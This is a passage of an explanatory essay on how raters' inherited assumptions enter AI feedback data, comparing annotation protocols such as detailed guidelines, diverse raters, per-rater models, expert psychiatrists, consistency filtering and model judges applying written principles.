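Even if blunt replies still sound the same to Martin, his employer can change what it asks him, whom else it asks, or what engineers do with the answers. It should first decide whether it wants his opinion at all. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, the company writes down one standard and raters apply it, whatever they think of it.

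### One reply under two kinds of instruction

Take the reply that Martin marked down: "No. That is the wrong form. Send the other one." A descriptive task would ask whether he personally finds it rude. He says yes, and a rater from a blunter town says no. Suppose 60 of 100 raters agree with Martin. His inherited assumption and the opposite one both go into the data unchanged, and anyone who looks at the labels can see that people disagree. If an engineer keeps only the majority label, the dataset records the reply as "rude" and loses the 40 dissenting labels. Röttger and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of collecting individual views.

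A prescriptive guideline might tell raters to mark a reply as rude only if it insults, mocks or threatens the user, and never just because it is short. Martin then has to mark a short reply as not rude, even if it makes him wince. The guideline overrides his schema, and he doesn't need to know that he has one. But if somebody from his own town writes the guideline, it might tell raters that a polite reply softens bad news. The rater from the blunter town then has to mark a reply that doesn't soften bad news as rude, and all 100 labels reflect an assumption that only 60 of the raters held.

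At least this assumption is written down, so people can read it and object. Röttger and colleagues count that as an advantage of guidelines, but they also warn that guideline writers may disregard marginalised people's views if they don't involve those people. A rule about softening bad news would look like common sense to writers who all grew up with it.

In a study of how much instructions matter, 60 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The twenty who went by their personal feelings agreed with one another 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the twenty who received only a short definition of hate speech and 93.7 percent for the twenty who followed detailed guidelines.

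Some of that agreement is due to chance, because people who give most posts the same label will often agree. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. If P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C). Kappa was 0.20 for personal feelings, which implies that chance would have produced about 67 percent agreement. It was 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

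The short definition therefore achieved nothing. Raters who had it seem to have used their own judgement, as Martin does when his instructions use the word "polite" without defining it. A company that works this way gets neither a usable survey of opinion nor a consistent standard.

The experiment shows that people can apply somebody else's standard, but not that the standard was fair. Guidelines also have gaps, which raters fill with their own judgement, and implicit biases may persist even where there is a rule. Closing the gaps requires long guidelines. A set for Facebook's moderators, shared by a whistleblower in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

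*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline each label rests on, since this information is otherwise lost. If Martin had to cite a rule whenever he marked a reply as rude, the company could see which rule led him to mark blunt replies that way. If he couldn't find one, he would probably be relying on his own idea of good manners.

### Asking different people about different replies

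The company could also recruit raters who grew up elsewhere. Their habits could compensate for Martin's in the final result, though they would not change his. Kirk and colleagues took this approach for PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which demographically balanced raters judged replies from 21 models.

But raters can choose only between the replies they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want the chatbot to refer to their faith and others would not. If every candidate reply is secular, the raters' choices can't reveal this difference, however carefully the company recruited them.

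Candidate replies are in fact very alike. The researchers classified models' answers to everyday requests on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. When a model produced four answers to the same request, on average only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional answer and only 30 percent included a survival one. The models' English answers matched the preferences of only 41 percent of the people surveyed. Four standard ways of adjusting a model had little success in moving it towards any of these values, even when the researchers used PRISM's original replies.

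The researchers got much better results by asking a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53 percent. Training on these sets worked better than training on replies sampled independently from 21 models. They used the same method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

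For Martin's employer, this means a hundred raters from blunter towns would make little difference if every candidate reply began "I'm afraid". Asking for diverse values might not help either, because the model could write religious, secular, cautious and adventurous replies and soften all of them. Somebody would have to ask for a blunt reply to get one, and people seldom ask for variety in something they haven't noticed. The researchers knew which values to look for because decades of surveys had identified them. A language model did the classifying, and it matched the researchers' labels 80 to 91 percent of the time on a set of model replies they had selected and labelled themselves.

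### Predicting each rater separately

Merging raters' labels removes the record of who disagreed, however varied the raters are. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, kept the labels separate. Their program turns each text into a list of numbers and learns a second list for each rater. It adds the two lists to predict how that rater would label that text.

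An earlier method trained a separate final layer of the program for each rater, which works badly for people who have labelled only a few texts. On tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and the pandemic, that method's predictions of individual raters' labels had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) of 61.9. A program that ignored individuals and always predicted the majority's label scored 66.8, and the new program scored 69.7. On a set of ironic posts, the new program led by only about one point, which is within the variation between runs. Modelling raters individually can therefore give less accurate predictions than ignoring their differences when there is too little data on each rater.

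A program like this might learn that Martin would call the blunt reply rude and that a colleague would not. It would preserve his assumption and record it as his, but it wouldn't correct anything until somebody decided whose predicted ratings should count. Gordon and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2022 called jury learning, in which the developer chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury and the program predicts its verdict. Martin's employer could choose six people from towns where people speak bluntly and six from towns where they speak more softly. It would need to know which raters came from which kind of town, and Mokhberian and colleagues caution that people's experience and outlook don't always match their demographic group.

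### Comparing notes and redesigning the task

Raters could also hold calibration sessions, in which they rate the same examples and discuss why they differed. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024) recommends such discussions but does not test them. If a colleague tells Martin that people in her town are brief to save each other time, he learns something he could not have found by examining himself. But if eight of the ten people in the session come from his town, they may well persuade her that the reply is rude, and agreement would rise in that case too.

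An experiment on a different kind of judgement suggests how easily raters follow one another. Duan, Ho and Yin (2022), in *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, asked American crowd workers to read short profiles of criminal defendants, which included their race, and to estimate the risk that they would reoffend within two years. The first experiment had 949 participants and the second 910. Some simply gave an estimate. Others also did one of the following:

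- considered whether the opposite prediction might be right
- judged an otherwise identical defendant of the other race
- took at least 15 more seconds to think
- saw what most earlier workers had predicted
- saw a prediction from a statistical model built to make false alarms about equally often for Black and white defendants
- learned after each estimate whether the person had in fact reoffended

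None of these designs significantly affected accuracy or, across ordinary cases, how equally workers treated the two races. They did affect how strict workers were. Those who saw earlier workers' predictions were among the strictest, and those who saw the model's predictions were relatively lenient. The earlier workers had been stricter than average and the model more lenient, so people may just have moved towards the predictions they saw.

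The first experiment also included profiles from a set of 17 on which Black and white people had disagreed sharply in an earlier study, with each group more lenient towards defendants of its own race. On these profiles, workers who saw the model's prediction treated the races more equally than those who saw their peers' predictions, considered the opposite prediction or imagined the other race. The paper does not report that they did significantly better than workers who only gave an estimate. Any gain in fairness may also have come from the model's prediction rather than the workers' own judgement.

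Duan and colleagues could build such a model because they had records of who reoffended and had chosen a measure of fairness. Nobody has a record of which replies are truly rude. Before a company could show Martin the prediction of a "fair" politeness model, it would have to decide which replies are rude, which is the judgment it was paying him to make.

The results also give some reason to doubt that careful thought makes people fairer. Workers who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more accurate and more lenient, but they treated the races less equally.

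Even without feedback, a company can bias raters by how it words the task. Gautam and Srinath note that instructions can prime people, and that information shown early can get more attention than it deserves. If Martin's form is headed "Report rude replies", he will probably find more of them. Draws and colleagues adapted a 12-point checklist from business psychology for people who design rating tasks. They reviewed three years of papers from one crowdsourcing conference and found that such biases might often have affected workers, but that researchers typically had not considered them.

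### Whether experts do better

Perhaps the company should hire raters with more expertise, which helps when a rater lacks a fact, such as what a dialect word means. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested expert raters on questions that also involve values. The researchers invented messages about mental health problems, and three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to them on eight five-point scales with detailed descriptions. The psychiatrists had first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and practice examples.

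The raters still disagreed a great deal. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales. Researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor.

In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent reason for their ratings. The first began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone. The second cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat. The third looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances, and wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. That expert gave 92 percent of replies a 2 for how well they explained the chatbot's limits. When the first expert gave a reply 4 on that scale, the third gave it 2 in 96 percent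 of cases, and averaging those two scores produces a 3 that reflects neither expert's judgement.

Jafari and colleagues call this a proof that such disagreement exists, and a sample of three psychiatrists trained in the United States supports little more than that. Each psychiatrist rated every reply only once, so we don't know how consistent their own ratings would have been. The intraclass correlation also falls when the replies are of similar quality, because raters then have little real difference to detect. The disagreement looks milder when measured in points. Ratings differed from the three experts' average by 0.60 points on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on replies about attention-deficit disorder.

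The experts had learned their approaches partly through training, much as Cohen acquired a view of logic at Oxford. A company that replaces crowd workers with experts may therefore replace assumptions people absorbed where they grew up with assumptions absorbed in professional training.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help. They think long discussion could make experts conform rather than discover a right answer, because there may not be one. This seems too pessimistic, at least about the chatbot's limits. All three experts could agree on whether a reply says that it comes from an AI, even if they disagree about whether it should have to, which is a matter of policy. If the company asked the two questions separately, the experts could keep their views on the policy, and somebody would have to decide it openly. Martin could likewise report that a reply contains no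 softening phrase and let his employer decide whether it should.

For disagreements that remain, Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their approach before they start, so that every rating comes with a label such as "safety first". This requires less of raters than AXLE does, because a psychiatrist can describe how she works without discovering where she is biased.

### Ratings that may not be preferences

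Every protocol described so far depends on raters having a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Position* that they always do. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same survey question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. They seemed to have had no opinion and to have produced one because somebody asked.

PRISM contains similar cases. On three occasions, one rater saw a chatbot answer a user's "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about how harmful requests are, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. These are extreme examples. When one person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by 15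 points or more in 20 percent of pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms.

One remedy is to remove the most inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing this with PluriHarms flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. In an appendix, they compare simulated five-rater panels drawn from all raters with panels drawn from only the more consistent or less consistent half. Using the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and using the less consistent half flipped 11. Together these 28 flips would be 18.6 percent of about 150 requests, so the reported figure may count both. If so, removing inconsistent raters alone would change about 11 percent of verdicts.

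The paper's abstract also says that filtering shifted average ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. In the main text, this figure is the gap between the two halves of raters, with the more consistent half judging requests 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing either half would shift the overall average by only 6.6 points.

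This is still a large effect. The filter mostly removes lenient raters, since the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. A chatbot trained on the remaining ratings would therefore probably refuse more requests. Race, gender, age, education, politics and religion explained very little of the difference in consistency among 97 raters, though modest differences could go undetected in a sample this small.

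Lenient raters may deserve less weight if they answer at random, but the measure does not show that they do, and the filter could be removing people who judge case by case. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation they would expect in a random selection of the same person's ratings. Someone who thinks every question about hacking is dangerous would therefore look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a security researcher's question from a thief's, even if the second person would give exactly the same answers next week.

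Asking raters the same question twice is a better test than self-scrutiny. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that raters with no opinion don't have to invent one.

Martin would easily pass the repeat test. He would call the blunt reply rude on Monday and again on Friday, because he has had a lifetime of practice. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a person can apply an unusual interpretation consistently. Three raters might take "helpful" to mean informative, comforting and practical, and each could get a perfect score for consistency. Filtering for consistency can remove noise, but it leaves inherited assumptions in place because raters apply them so steadily. It is also still unknown whether filtering produces better reward models.

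### Written principles applied by a model

A company can also replace human raters with a language model for some of this work. Engineers write down principles, the model picks which of two replies follows them better, and the company uses those choices in training instead of human ones. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published long documents about how their models should behave.

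Such a document is a prescriptive guideline for a model rater. Like a guideline for human raters, it is open to criticism, but it is much easier to revise. If users complain that the chatbot is long-winded, the authors can add that short replies are not rude and have the model judge every pair again overnight, which is faster than retraining several hundred raters.

Martin's assumption could still enter if the authors write that a considerate reply softens bad news. It could also enter if they write only "Choose the more considerate reply", because the model would then have to interpret "considerate". The model learned the word from people's writing and usually from human feedback as well, so it may choose the softened reply just as Martin did. Since Llama and Gemma lean towards different values before any feedback, two judges could also apply the same principle differently. A single model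 also repeats its own interpretation millions of times, without the variety among human raters that lets their quirks partly cancel out.

Asking the public to choose the principles would not necessarily solve this. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never thought about, and that "AI should be honest" might get different support from "AI should not deceive users". They suggest testing principles in several wordings and making people choose between principles that conflict. For example, almost everybody favours both clarity and kindness, but people judging the blunt reply have to choose between them.

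Developers often check a model that acts as a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. If those people come from Martin's town, a model that shares their manners will score very well on this check.

### How the protocols compare

| Protocol | Grade of correction | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed guidelines | Override, where a rule covers the case | Kappa of 0.78, against 0.20 for personal views (Röttger and colleagues) | Drafting, training and time to look up rules |
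| Recording each rater's view | None until somebody combines the views | Reveals disagreement but does not reduce bias | Dozens of raters or more for each text |
| Diverse raters and varied replies | Compensate | Models learned values that ordinary candidate replies hid (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) | Recruitment and translation in several countries |
| Predicting raters separately | Compensate, once somebody chooses the weights | Small gains in predicting individual labels (Mokhberian and colleagues) | Many labels per rater, stored by person |
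| Discussion between raters | Override or undo, but it may spread the majority's assumption | Psychiatrists still disagreed after 90 minutes (Jafari and colleagues) | Paid time and less independent ratings |
| Feedback from a model built to be fair | Override | Fairer than three other designs on selected cases (Duan and colleagues) | An agreed measure of fairness |
| Expert raters | Override, where they know a relevant fact | Poor agreement on questions of value (Jafari and colleagues) | High fees |
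| Removing inconsistent raters | None for a steady assumption | Changes verdicts, with unknown effects on trained models (Ghafouri and colleagues) | About 5 percent more ratings |
| Written principles applied by a model | Override of raters' assumptions, but not of the authors' or the model's | Mostly argument so far (Ghafouri and colleagues) | Little per reply, plus drafting and checks |

The word "undo" appears only once in the table, as a possibility, because none of these studies tested whether raters' own schemata had changed. Whether they changed may not matter for the chatbot's users, who never meet Martin.

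### What agreement is worth

Companies often treat agreement between raters as a sign of good data, which is reasonable under a prescriptive guideline. If two people apply the same rule to the same post and get different answers, one of them has made a mistake or the rule is unclear. Röttger and colleagues say that somebody should then correct the label or rewrite the rule. People who are subject to a rule also have a strong interest in having it applied consistently. Dana, for example, would not want the removal of her post to depend on which moderator was on duty.

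Without a guideline, agreement among raters shows much less. If 95 of 100 raters from Martin's town call the blunt reply rude, that doesn't mean the other five were careless.

Jafari and colleagues therefore want developers to preserve disagreements among experts and use them. When experts differ sharply over a reply, the system could respond more cautiously or refer the case to a person. This is sensible for suicide, where errors are grave, but a chatbot still has to say something to a frightened user while she waits. The developer has to choose one approach for that reply, and a record of the disagreement mainly lets other people see that there was a choice.

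Keeping every view also means keeping the prejudiced ones. Raters who deny that racial inequality exists see less racism in posts attacking Black people, and their labels are as consistent as anyone's. A developer can store those labels for study without letting them influence the chatbot, but needs a reason to exclude them beyond their unpopularity, because a rule against unpopular views would also exclude the five people who didn't mind the blunt reply.

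When raters disagree about manners, the company can often avoid choosing between them. It could train the chatbot to give both kinds of reply and let users say which they prefer. Martin's ratings would help the chatbot write for people who like bad news softened, and his colleague's for people who just want to know which form to send.
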